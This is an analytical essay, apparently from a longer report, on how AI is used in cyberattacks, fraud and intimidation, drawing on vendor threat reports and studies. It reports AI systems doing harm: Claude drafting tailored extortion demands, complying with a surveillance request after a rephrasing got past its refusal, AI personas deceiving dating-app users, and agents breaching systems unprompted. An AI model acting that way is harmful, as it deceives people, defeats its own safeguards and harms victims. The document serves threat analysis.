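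Google found the system on an exposed server that also held data stolen from victims, so at least some of the attacks had succeeded. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that Google didn't disclose how many organisations had fallen victim. Google acknowledged that some AI-generated exploits failed and that autonomous tools often left traces that security teams could recognise.

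Whether this was the first autonomous attack depends on the definition. Google evidently did not count the campaign that Unit 42 analysed in July. exploit_agent also needed people to build it and give it access to AI models, and its operator seemed particularly interested in French media, entertainment and education sites. But the February conclusion that AI could not run attacks alone no longer holds. The evidence that it can comes from attacks on known flaws in systems without the latest updates, which is much easier than breaking into a well-defended network and staying there unnoticed.

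Agents have also broken into systems when nobody intended it, which is not misuse. For example, PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* reports that agents stole data from the software platform Hugging Face in the summer.

### How common the different uses are

Anthropic says that the dramatic cases in its September report are not typical. Its study of 832 banned accounts gives a better picture of what most attackers do. Anthropic banned these accounts for breaking its rules on cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated safeguards or its investigators identified them. Researchers summarised each account's activity and analysed it using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques.

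Anthropic found that 560 of the 832 account holders (67.3%) used AI for preparatory work such as writing malware, while 54 (6.5%) used it for later stages such as moving through a network. The share of account holders it rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56% over the period.

A rise that large is unlikely to be due to chance, even if the company compared only 100 accounts at each end of the period. A more serious possibility is that the mix of accounts it caught changed. If its investigators got better at finding dangerous users, or concentrated on them, the share rated as risky would rise even if customers behaved as before. Anthropic also devised the risk score itself. It concluded that high-risk attackers now differ from low-risk ones mainly in how well they organise AI to link the parts of an attack, rather than in technical skill. A score that gives weight to this will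 rise as agents become more common, whether or not the attacks do more damage.

The 6.5% figure is also hard to interpret. Many attackers never get inside a network, and Anthropic may have banned others before they did, so the low figure does not necessarily mean that AI was little help there. The study cannot include people who escaped detection or used another company's model. Its data end in March 2026, before most of the autonomous attacks described above came to light.

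*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) is a public record of reported attacks since 2023 in which the attackers are said or credibly suspected to have used AI. It contained 289 attacks by 17 November 2026. AI acted alone in 25 of them, worked semi-autonomously in 67 and assisted a person in the other 197. The table combines the first two groups as attacks in which AI did the attack work itself.

| Year | Reported attacks | AI did attack work | Share |
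|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026 (to 17 November) | 177 | 79 | 45% |

The record counts published reports, not attacks, so the total would rise if security companies wrote about AI more often. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, told ITPro that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". If he is roughly right, the 177 reports cover a tiny fraction of the attacks that involved AI in 2026.

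An increase in the number of reports does not easily explain why AI did the attack work in a growing share of cases. Journalists' interests could explain part of the growth, because by late 2026 a hacker who asked a chatbot for help with some code was hardly newsworthy. The true share is therefore probably well below 45%. Among the accounts that Anthropic banned, many of which would never have made the news, use of AI in the later stages of an attack was rare.

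The evidence also varies in quality. *AI Hacking Incidents* grades 146 of the cases as confirmed, 110 as strong and 33 as suspected, and only 57 were reported by two or more independent publishers. The record includes frauds that used faked voices or video calls. In most of these, AI assisted a person, so leaving them out would lower the total but raise the share of cases in which AI did the attack work.

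### Old weaknesses, found faster

In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Many of the attackers used agent software designed for authorised security testing, and one such program was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October. But the NCSC found that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and that the agents used tools a typical attacker already had.

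The agency added that current agents are noisy and therefore easy to detect, and that ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. Hultquist made a similar point about Google's findings, telling Matthews that attackers are mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale".

This evidence suggests that AI has not given attackers a way through good defences, but it could still make a large difference. Many organisations have old flaws and forgotten passwords that no attacker has exploited, because finding them used to take more effort than it was worth. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (NCSC, 2026) warns that a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes. If AI makes these weaknesses easy enough to find that attackers start exploiting them, losses could rise a great deal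 without any new kind of attack.

Some of these criminals might have attacked anyway and just switched to new tools. Neither the NCSC's observation nor the incident record can rule this out. A count that doesn't depend on detecting AI use would be more useful. One suggestive example is Google's count of exploited zero-days, which Otto reports was 22 in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. But a single month is weak evidence, and better detection could account for some of the increase.

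The NCSC found nothing new in the incidents it had seen, but attackers elsewhere have used AI to find new flaws. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates, whose agents searched network equipment for weaknesses and produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Most were not proven to work in an attack, but in its own laboratory the group confirmed several unknown flaws in a major security product.

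Anthropic nevertheless says that none of the operations it describes depended on an entirely new technique. Both statements can be true, because a flaw can be new to the software's maker and still be of a familiar kind. Installing updates promptly does not protect against such a flaw until the maker releases a fix.

AI-written exploits also often fail. After the developers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws in October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most did not work and were probably AI-generated. Attackers can test exploits with little effort and discard the failures, so this limits them only modestly. The NCSC used stronger language on 1 December, warning in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in AI models changes the risk for all organisations.

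### Whether skilled labour was the limit

The cases leave little doubt that AI can do much of the work of a cyberattack. Agents have carried out every stage from reconnaissance to data theft in real operations, and by late 2026 they had completed the whole sequence without direction against poorly maintained systems. There is no comparable public case of an agent working alone for months inside a well-guarded network, or making money from what it stole. The first premise is therefore well supported for common, opportunistic attacks but only partly supported for the hardest ones.

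The second premise is harder to establish, because it concerns attacks that did not happen before AI. The most relevant cases are those in which very few people did what used to require a team. Anthropic describes a politically motivated hacker who worked alone, targeted 42 European political parties, media outlets and related organisations, and broke into at least 14 of them. The hacker also built a search service that let anyone look up people linked to a political movement in tens of millions of stolen records. Anthropic thinks a campaign like this would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier.

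That is a judgement about what others would have needed, not a measurement of what this hacker could do without AI. The Chinese undergraduates were not beginners either. One had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. Anthropic argues that AI has largely removed the skill gap between individuals and states, but these cases are at least as consistent with AI multiplying the output of people who were already capable.

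Researchers at the security firm Cisco Talos examined files that attackers had left behind and also found that prior skill had a large effect on what attackers achieved with AI. According to *Keep going bro, you've got this*, beginners managed to create malicious tools, but with limited abilities and limited success, while advanced users built far more sophisticated ones.

People who already have some skill seem to have been limited mainly by time, and this is the limit AI has most clearly eased. One person can now pursue dozens of victims at once, and can start another break-in immediately after one that took hours. It is less clear how much this raises total losses from theft, since AI has not removed the work of turning stolen data into money or the risk of arrest. The second premise is therefore most convincing for espionage and political attacks, where those limits matter less. For theft,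 it holds only until criminals have more stolen data than they can sell or use for extortion.

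## Fraud and impersonation

Fraud means deceiving a person to get money or some other advantage, such as a password or a job. Many crimes combine fraud with hacking into a machine, as the Binance theft did. Phishing messages, for example, trick people into giving up the login details an intruder needs. But when deceived victims make the payment themselves, there may be no software flaw to repair.

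### The work that goes into a fraud

A fraudster has to find suitable people, win their trust in a language they speak, pass as someone else, and then collect and launder the money. Some frauds take far more work than others. A phishing email may need no conversation, whereas a romance scam, in which the fraudster poses as a lover or close friend, can take months of daily messages.

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 insiders from scam companies in Southeast Asia. These companies form romantic or friendly attachments with victims, then steer them towards fake cryptocurrency investments. Most of the insiders were low-level workers, many of them survivors of human trafficking. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% made first contact with targets and kept up the conversations, largely from scripts. The remaining 13%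 managed the business, ran the technology, laundered the money and took over each conversation when it was time to request large sums. Across the interviews, insiders consistently described the same handover to senior staff.

From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI, and all 34 insiders they interviewed in that period reported daily use of ChatGPT. Workers used it to translate messages, improve their tone and draft replies. Some companies were testing ways for one worker to handle several victims at once, but nobody described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. The main obstacle was that trafficked workers still cost less than a model.

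That finding complicates the premise that a shortage of labour limits fraud, since these companies met their need for workers through forced labour. But forced labour requires buildings, guards and recruiters, and police can raid the compounds. Gressel and colleagues expect automation to spread as models get cheaper and raids become more frequent.

Cheaper conversation could also change who becomes a victim. Scam companies drop targets early if they have little money or seldom reply, because building trust takes so much work. Suppose, hypothetically, that a long conversation costs $200 in labour and one target in 50 pays. The company then needs $10,000 from each person who pays just to cover the conversations. If the cost falls to $5, it needs only $250, so people who were once too poor to be worth deceiving become targets.

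### A network of dating apps

By April 2026, an app studio in China had automated most of the conversations on its dating apps, according to Anthropic's September 2026 report. The studio ran more than 20 of these apps for users in the United States. It advertised the service as fully human, but Claude ran about three-quarters of the profiles. In two weeks, Anthropic found more than 4,700 of these AI personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people and accounted for about 2.36 million messages.

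The studio made money by selling coins, which users needed to continue matching and messaging after they had used up an allowance. It instructed its personas never to admit that they were automated and to deflect requests for photos or video calls. Its software also invented likes and profile visits, and tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

Real people were behind the other quarter of the profiles. The studio paid them for each message, video call and social media follow, and they did what Claude couldn't, such as appearing live on camera. Their typing was partly automated. A smaller AI model suggested three replies, and the worker tapped one. A separate model produced profile pictures.

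The total comes to about 169,000 messages a day. Matching that would take about 175 people, each sending one message every 30 seconds for eight hours every day. The Myanmar division had roughly 260 people doing this kind of work, so an established scam company could reach that volume, but the app studio didn't have to house, train or guard a workforce of that size. The 25,000 users averaged about 94 messages each, or nearly seven a day, so many of them must have had a real exchange rather than a single greeting.

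People still did a small but important part of the work. A user who had seen one real person on video had reason to believe that the other profiles were real too, so a few calls could make many automated conversations more credible. This arrangement suits the offender better than one in which every victim needs a fixed number of hours of human attention.

Anthropic gives no figure for what users lost or how many of them paid. The 25,000 people all talked to a persona, but some may have guessed the truth or spent nothing. Selling coins also differs from persuading someone to hand over their savings, a task scam companies still left to their most experienced staff. The case is strong evidence that AI can conduct the conversations in a fraud on a large scale, but it doesn't show that AI can complete a high-value fraud.

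### Romance and recovery scams

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes two operations that divided the work between people and AI differently. The first, which OpenAI calls Date Bait, offered young Indonesian men a fake dating service and probably operated from Cambodia. The scammers used ChatGPT to write advertisements, and a chatbot posing as a receptionist greeted the men who responded. People then took over with help from AI, and a "mentor" pressed each victim to make a series of increasingly large payments.

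The scammers also used AI to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff, and to write daily reports on how much each victim might still pay. Their own messages suggest that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify either figure.

The other operation, False Witness, targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. Scammers posed as lawyers or American officials and offered to recover the losses for an advance fee. They used ChatGPT mainly to translate messages to and from their targets, though they also made fake membership cards for a bar association. One website imitated the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), the FBI's office for reports of online crime. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 10,516 complaints about recovery scams involving cryptocurrency, with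 losses of $1.4 billion, although that sum may include what victims lost in the original scam.

In the dating-app network, AI held most conversations, and people supplied proof that a real person was there. In Date Bait, AI handled the opening before people put pressure on the victims. False Witness used AI mainly to overcome a language barrier. None of the three operations left the whole fraud to AI, and each needed a way to reach victims that a language model could not provide by itself. OpenAI concludes from its cases that the way scammers reach people, such as through targeted advertising, contributes significantly to their success regardless of how much AI they use, but it says the evidence is too fragmentary to compare scams reliably.

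### Remote workers under false names

North Korea places workers in remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities, and their salaries bring in money despite international sanctions. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) cites FBI assessments that the scheme earns hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The regime used to select these workers young and train them for years, so the number of trained people probably limited how many it could place.

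Anthropic found workers who lied about who they were and seemed unable to write basic code or a professional email without Claude, yet were passing technical interviews and keeping engineering jobs. They used Claude to invent career histories and prepare for interviews, but about 80% of their use was consistent with doing a job they already had, and most of that was ordinary programming.

This is the clearest case of AI replacing skill that a fraud once required. But Anthropic saw only workers who used its product, and those who depended on it most would stand out. It does not report that North Korea has more workers in foreign companies than before. It judges that each worker can probably hold several jobs at once, but this is not based on a count.

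The damage is also hard to measure as a loss, because the employer gets work in return for the salary. The harm lies in where the money goes and in having an impostor inside the company's network. The FBI makes a similar point about applicants who use faked voices in job interviews, who generally seem to want access to computer networks.

### Phishing by people and by AI

Experiments can compare what fraudsters achieve with and without AI, at least for parts of a fraud. Case files rarely allow that comparison. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) tested spear phishing, which is phishing tailored to the recipient. The researchers split 101 participants into four groups, sent each group a different kind of email, and recorded how many people clicked on a link. The click rate was 12% for generic phishing emails, 54% for emails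 by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails, and 56% for AI emails with human help.

With about 25 people in each group, the tailored emails clearly did better than the generic ones. The tie between AI and the experts is much less certain, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about 28 percentage points in either direction. The experts also only partly personalised their emails, describing a project broad enough to suit many research interests. The evidence is stronger that AI produced effective tailored emails without a person writing each one.

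*Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) cites a much larger experiment with a similar result. In this study of 9,000 people at a large university, emails that appeared to come from inside the organisation were as effective when written by AI as when written by communications professionals.

Criminals don't seem to have made full use of AI's ability to personalise phishing emails. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compared AI-written emails with 3,937 targeted phishing emails from a database of real reports. AI judges scored the AI-written emails 75% to 92% for personalisation and the reported ones 8.6%. The ratings don't show which emails would have deceived more people, and AI may have helped to write some of the reported ones. But if personalisation is now so cheap and most criminals still don't use it, either they have been slow to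 adopt it or they already make enough money from bulk messages.

Equal click rates do not imply equal losses, because after clicking, the recipient may notice something strange about the web page, or a bank may stop the payment.

### Trust and donations

Romance scams depend on trust built over time. To test whether AI can create it, Gressel and colleagues had volunteers exchange text messages with two partners for seven days. The volunteers thought both partners were people, but one was an AI agent that wrote short, informal messages with realistic delays. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Of the 22 volunteers who finished, 46% did so for the AI and 18% for the human. They also gave the AI higher trust scores.

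Those percentages represent about ten and four people, respectively. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, who took part as one of their regular duties and had none of a real scammer's experience or desperation. The AI also recommended a productivity app while the human partners recommended a puzzle app, and one app may have been more appealing than the other. The experiment shows that an AI can pass as a person and win trust over a week, but not that it does this better than a professional scammer.

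In a larger study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments for the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. In the last, 2,888 people had a text conversation and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Of these, 1,528 talked to Claude Opus 4.6, 1,019 to one of 18 professional canvassers, and 341 to a chatbot about an unrelated topic.

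Compared with the unrelated chat, talking to Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and talking to a canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence. Claude's effect was more than three times as large, but that ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The gap of about 15 pence is well established. When the researchers offered participants another chance to donate roughly four and a half months later, they detected no effect from either kind of conversation, though a fraud victim would already have paid by then.

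In an earlier experiment on political opinions, the AI beat elite debaters who had received coaching, but its lead disappeared when the researchers restricted it to human typing speed and message length. An AI that poses as a person has to work under much the same restrictions or risk giving itself away. It might therefore only match skilled human persuaders, which would still be enough for a fraudster who can't find or afford one.

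Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt a partner had lied had almost no connection with how much of what the partner told them was inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). But they were judging claims about public policy, and people may be more careful when someone asks for their savings.

The volunteers and donors were in a different position from fraud victims. The volunteers had agreed to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, so nobody had to overcome a stranger's reluctance to reply. They had also joined a university study, which gave them some reason to think the app was safe. The donors risked at most a pound they had just received, and they gave it to a real charity. The experiments are good evidence that AI can change what people do through conversation, but we can infer little from them about how many people would send a stranger $10,000.

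The volunteers may also have been harder to deceive than real victims, because scam companies look for people who are lonely, trusting and able to pay. An average across ordinary volunteers could understate the effect on the people scammers target.

### Voices and faces

AI can also copy a particular person's voice or face, which few fraudsters could do convincingly before. The FBI describes calls in which a cloned voice imitates a relative in distress. Victims reported losing more than $5 million to these calls in 2025. The FBI also describes payment requests in the voice of a company executive, and fake videos in which celebrities or business leaders endorse an investment.

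In live video, AI still mostly disguises a person, who has to sit in front of the camera and answer questions. Gressel and colleagues found that scam companies routinely used face-swapping software for brief calls to prove that a persona was real. The dating-app studio paid people to appear on its calls, perhaps because a real face and a real social media account were cheap and more convincing.

Faked voice and video calls can defeat the common precaution of asking to see or hear the sender of a suspicious text message. Checking through a separate channel, such as phoning a relative on a number already known to be theirs, doesn't depend on spotting a fake.

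### What victims report losing

Reported losses to the FBI from internet crime reached $20.9 billion in 2025, up 26% from 2024. Fraud accounted for $17.7 billion, or 85%. The FBI also published losses from AI-related scams for the first time, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). It counted 22,364 complaints about these scams, with losses of $893 million. The table uses the FBI's figures, with shares calculated from them. Business email compromise is fraud that uses a hacked or imitated business account, usually to redirect a payment.

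| Type of crime | Reported losses, 2025 | Losses in AI-related complaints | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical or customer support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and similar confidence scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Impersonation of government | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
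| Employment fraud | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% |
| All internet crime | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

The true share of losses involving AI is probably far higher than 4.3%. Victims can report the use of AI only if they suspect it, and a well-translated message gives them little reason to. The FBI attributes most cryptocurrency investment fraud, which cost Americans $7.2 billion, to organised groups in Southeast Asia. If those groups use ChatGPT as routinely as the insiders told Gressel and colleagues, AI played some part in a large share of those losses.

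Some of those victims would have lost their money without AI. The label could also cover complaints in which AI was only the bait, such as a fake investment in an AI company. The label applied to $632 million of the more than $8 billion in investment losses. The FBI argues that this gap shows many victims don't recognise AI, but the gap alone can't establish that, because frauds without AI would also produce it.

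The trend over time is no more conclusive. Reported losses rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT was released in November of that year, and then took three years to double again. Fraud was already growing quickly for other reasons, and reported losses did not obviously grow faster once chatbots became common. AI might still have kept losses rising when they would otherwise have levelled off.

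These figures also cover only losses reported to one American agency, and many victims never report theirs. The FBI published its 2025 report in April 2026, so comparable figures for 2026 are unlikely before spring 2027. Those will be the first to cover a period when networks like the dating apps are known to have operated.

### Whether labour was the limit on fraud

Current AI systems can clearly do most of the computer work in many frauds. They can write, translate, keep up a persona and hold thousands of conversations at once. The evidence comes from real operations as well as experiments. People still provide live proof of identity, press victims for large sums at the end and do much of the work of moving money. Because these tasks take up a small part of the total hours, they limit the automation of fraud less than a single difficult step limits the automation of an intrusion.

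A shortage of skilled labour has held back some fraudsters but not others. Lack of skill probably limited North Korea's remote workers, and AI has eased that limit. The large scam companies had plenty of labour and in 2025 still found it cheaper than AI, so AI mainly helps them work in more languages, improve quality and protect themselves from raids. Small groups without a scam compound stand to gain most, because they can now run conversations that once needed a large staff.

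The need to move money and avoid arrest seems to limit the large scam companies less than it limits many other criminals. Gressel and colleagues cite estimates that scam-linked accounts laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency over four years, and that police catch fewer than 0.05% of the perpetrators. The need to reach victims may limit them more. Once conversations take little effort, a fraudster's income depends increasingly on advertisements, app stores and messaging accounts, which other companies control and can take away.

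## Intimidation at scale

Intimidation means using fear to make people act or fall silent. It doesn't depend on a false belief, whereas fraud fails once the victim sees through it. A journalist who learns that the secret police have a file on her parents may stop writing because she understands what that means. Persuasion and propaganda aim to change what people think, but a frightened person may just stop voicing opinions she still holds.

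Intimidation overlaps with several other abuses. Extortion combines intimidation with a demand, usually for money. Harassment may involve no demand, though it often drives victims offline. In state repression, the government can also arrest people or punish their relatives. Some threats also involve fraud. For example, someone posing as an immigration official can frighten only people who believe the impersonation.

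### Why intimidation took so many people

A general warning to thousands of people takes little effort to send but is easy to ignore. A specific threat is more frightening but takes more work. Someone has to find a government's critics, read what they post, connect anonymous accounts to real names, learn what each person fears losing, and approach them one at a time in a language they speak. Governments had too few officers to watch everyone, which gave minor critics some protection.

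Most of this work is reading, translating, summarising and writing, which current AI systems do well. But carrying out a threat, such as arresting someone or waiting outside their parents' home, still takes people.

### China's "cyber special operations"

One of the most detailed descriptions of a state intimidation campaign comes from OpenAI's February 2026 report. It describes one ChatGPT user, associated with Chinese law enforcement, who asked the chatbot to edit status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". The status reports mentioned 300 operators in one province, similar teams in others, and thousands of accounts, many of them fake, on Chinese networks and more than 300 foreign platforms.

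The user referred to over 100 tactics. Many were ordinary propaganda, but others were meant to frighten or exhaust particular people. Operators published personal information about more than 20 dissidents. They spread a fake obituary and gravestone photos for Jie Lijian, a dissident who was still alive. Plain-clothes officers put up hostile posters near the homes of one critic's relatives. Operators also posed as US immigration officials and warned a dissident, apparently living in the United States, that their public statements had broken the law.

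Operators also forged documents from a US county court and presented them to a social media company, hoping it would take down content, but they later abandoned the attempt. They were still trying to silence someone, but by deceiving the company rather than frightening the dissident.

ChatGPT had a small part in this, mostly polishing the reports. In October 2025, the user asked it to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who is now prime minister, and it refused. About two weeks later, the user returned with a status report on the campaign, which had gone ahead anyway. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* reports that the operators probably used Chinese models running on their own computers. Other status reports describe using such models to monitor and profile people and to translate and write posts,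 though OpenAI couldn't confirm this.

In this case, an existing harassment operation began using AI. The fake obituary dates from August 2023, and that year the US Justice Department accused Chinese officers of harassing dissidents abroad with many of the same methods. The organisation had 300 operators in one province, so it did not depend on AI for its workforce. CyberScoop's *Chinese group’s ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics* also concludes that most of the offenders in OpenAI's report used AI in limited ways to amplify what they already did.

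The official who wrote the status reports was also describing his own side's work, and he may have exaggerated its success. OpenAI found online activity that matched several of his claims, including a rare hashtag from the Takaichi campaign, but could not check the offline claims.

In one report, the user's unit recorded more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 received over 300 shares or comments. More than 99% of the posts therefore had little visible effect as propaganda. Shares and comments are a much weaker measure of intimidation, because a threat can work even if only its target reads it. The user also claimed that some dissidents had posted less or given up entirely. Three of the accounts the operators had targeted were still active in late November 2025, but OpenAI chose accounts it could still find, and people who had stopped posting would be harder to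 notice.

### Security offices that used Claude

Anthropic's September 2026 report provides better evidence about labour. Its overview describes a Chinese intelligence unit for religious affairs that once had many teams of analysts and is now a single office using an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. The detailed case study describes only one operator doing the work of a team of analysts, and gives no staff numbers before or after.

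The operator compiled files on Catholic cardinals across Asia, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhists and followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. Some of the people in the files were private citizens. Each file listed scandals and anything else that officials could use as leverage.

This is good evidence that AI replaced analysts, but it is less clear that the office learned as much as the old teams did. Even at 2,000 investigations a month, each person in an office of ten would have to finish about nine every working day, so many were probably short summaries that nobody checked closely. But errors matter less in intimidation than in most intelligence work, because police who question the wrong person still frighten that person and others who hear about it.

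Three other operations belonged to city-level Chinese police and state security. In one, a police academy student used Claude to name ten private citizens for "control", which covered stopping people from petitioning the authorities, summoning them for coercive talks and monitoring their movements. Claude had refused an earlier request but complied when the student rephrased it. Anthropic doesn't report whether police acted on the list.

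In another case, a state security bureau used Claude for daily briefings on dissidents abroad and asked for the meeting point and route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. The bureau also wrote a manual so that the rest of its staff could work the same way. These three cases show AI becoming part of routine police work, though none shows that the offices needed fewer staff. This routine use could matter more in the long run if every bureau adopts it.

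Two Iranian units illustrate the same difference. One was a large organisation, with seven departments and offices across the country, that claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a single year. It added Claude as a tool, using it to analyse 155,216 tweets, and named 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. The other, a provincial unit in Qom, used Claude for its software engineering. Among other things, the unit built a browser extension that posed as a prayer-times app and harvested the identities of social media users. Claude seems to have done work for which this unit would otherwise have needed programmers.

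In a Chinese operation aimed at Uyghurs in Syria, an operator who spoke no Arabic used Claude to write to people there in the local dialect, translate their replies, and try to recruit them as informants on Uyghur military units. The operator offered money, but also noted which people still had relatives in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where most Uyghurs live. Anthropic points out that only China's domestic security services could use those relatives as leverage. The operation could have used that leverage to intimidate people, but Anthropic doesn't report any threats.

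Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says that AI makes state surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*. If so, the effect depends on what governments do with the labour they save. An office can cut its staff and watch the same people for less money, or keep its staff and watch many more people. The cases include an example of an office cutting staff while keeping the same targets, but no clear example of one keeping its staff to watch more people.

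### One consultant and 25 million SIM cards

A single customer, probably an independent consultant working with Mali's state intelligence service, used Claude in place of a team of engineers to design and write most of a surveillance platform called Lakana 360. Anthropic says the platform covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls, can recognise the same voice on different SIM cards, and flags people who use encryption.

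An intelligence officer can enter any phone number into the platform, and a language model writes a file on its owner. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the consultant had that check removed from the part of the platform that writes the files. AI saves labour both in building the platform and in analysing what it collects.

Mali might have obtained a similar system without AI. Governments can already buy surveillance software, and the same report describes an account that apparently belonged to a commercial vendor with customers in the Gulf. AI may have made the platform cheaper, faster to build or easier to adapt, rather than making it possible. The report does not give a price for either kind of system.

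Anthropic banned the consultant, but the platform runs on local models and remains in use. The report doesn't say whether anyone has come to harm through it. It notes that the US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented Mali's security services detaining and abducting opposition figures and journalists, so a file from the platform could have serious consequences.

### Extortion with stolen data

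Criminals usually threaten to expose or destroy something, since they can't arrest anyone. Anthropic's August 2025 report describes a criminal who used Claude Code to break into and extort organisations, potentially affecting at least 17 in a single month. The targets included healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The demands were usually between $75,000 and $500,000, and occasionally higher.

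This extortionist threatened to publish victims' data, rather than encrypting it and selling back the key as many do. Criminals can encrypt files without reading them, but a threat to publish works best when they know what the victim would least like others to see, and finding that out can mean reading an enormous number of documents. Claude read the documents, used the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote each victim a separate note that referred to its finances and the regulations it might have broken. It also suggested other ways to profit, including extorting the individuals named in the files.

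The case is strong evidence that AI can do the work of tailoring threats, since one person handled as many victims as would once have required a team. It is much weaker evidence that tailored threats bring in more money, because Anthropic doesn't report how many victims paid. Even an organisation that the criminal understands well may refuse to pay, because it can't be sure the criminal will delete the data afterwards.

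### Blackmail with fabricated images

Blackmailing someone with an intimate image used to require a real image or the skill to make a convincing fake. AI can now produce a fake from an ordinary photograph. Knowing that the image is fake may be little comfort to the victim, because the threat concerns what friends, parents or employers will think. Some of the tools are apps built only to make such images, so the spread of this abuse has little to do with AI reaching human level at office work.

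Wolbers, Cubitt and colleagues (2025), in *Sexual extortion of Australian adolescents*, surveyed 1,953 people aged 16 to 18 in mid-2024. Of these, 220 (11.3%) said that someone had at some point threatened to share an intimate image of them unless they met a demand. Among those threatened, 41.4% said the material had been digitally manipulated, or about 4.7% of everyone surveyed.

Images can be manipulated without AI, and the survey didn't ask which tools the offenders used. The participants belonged to online panels that reward people for answering surveys, so they may not be typical of Australian teenagers. Some victims may have preferred to say that a real image had been altered.

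Among participants who said they had never shared intimate material, 6.1% had faced such a threat, compared with 25.1% of those who had shared some. Fabricated images could explain part of the 6.1%, but so could secret recordings and reluctance to admit sharing a picture. If fabrication is the main reason, the usual advice never to send intimate pictures protects people less than it once did.

AI contributes to this crime mainly by supplying the fabricated image. A shortage of labour probably did not limit the crime before. Wolbers and colleagues found that 45.9% of victims received the first threat less than a day after first contact, so the offenders had spent little time winning their trust. Organised criminals had also begun to take an interest before fabricated images became so easy to make. AI could still save labour after the first threat, since about a third of victims received threats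 several times a day.

UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026) reports a larger study with a better sample. Researchers surveyed about 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 in each of 11 countries, choosing households to represent the whole population. They estimate that at least 1.2 million children had images of themselves turned into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. In some of the countries, one child in 25 was affected.

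UNICEF's figure counts fabricated images whether or not anyone used them as a threat. Classmates may make such images to humiliate someone without demanding anything. The Australian survey measured blackmail but did not establish whether AI was involved. Blackmail and image fabrication are both common, but neither study shows how often they occur together.

### Falling silent

Intimidators often want to silence people, but researchers seldom measure that silence. An exception is a UN Women survey from late 2025 of 641 women in 119 countries, mostly journalists, activists and writers. *Tipping point* (Posetti, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that 6% had been targeted with deepfakes or other manipulated images, and about a quarter had experienced some form of abuse involving AI. To avoid abuse, 41% censored themselves on social media, and 19% had censored themselves at work because of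 online violence.

The share of women journalists who censored themselves on social media rose from 30% in a 2020 survey to 45% in a similar survey in 2025. With 714 and 351 respondents, a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the surveys questioned different groups of women, and women who had suffered abuse may have been more willing to take part.

The survey also doesn't establish that AI caused the rise, because the question covered every kind of online violence and the women worked in a political climate that Posetti and colleagues describe as increasingly authoritarian. It is still good evidence that online abuse silences people, which some of the state cases only suggest. To estimate AI's share, researchers would need to compare women who had faced abuse involving AI with women who had faced similar abuse without it.

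### Surveillance without a threat

Many of these women were holding back to avoid future abuse, so fear can silence people without a new threat. This makes the definition of intimidation harder to apply. If a government records everyone's phone calls, for example, people who know about the recordings may be afraid to speak freely, even if the government never threatens anyone.

Whether this is intimidation depends on the government's aim, because misuse means causing harm on purpose. One useful test is whether the surveillance would work equally well if nobody knew about it. Recordings meant to catch a smuggler work best in secret, while those meant to keep a population quiet work only if people know or suspect that they exist. A government is intimidating people if it publicises its surveillance, or encourages rumours about it, to make them watch what they say. If it tries to keep the system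 secret and the news gets out, people's silence is a side effect, though the harm may be just as great.

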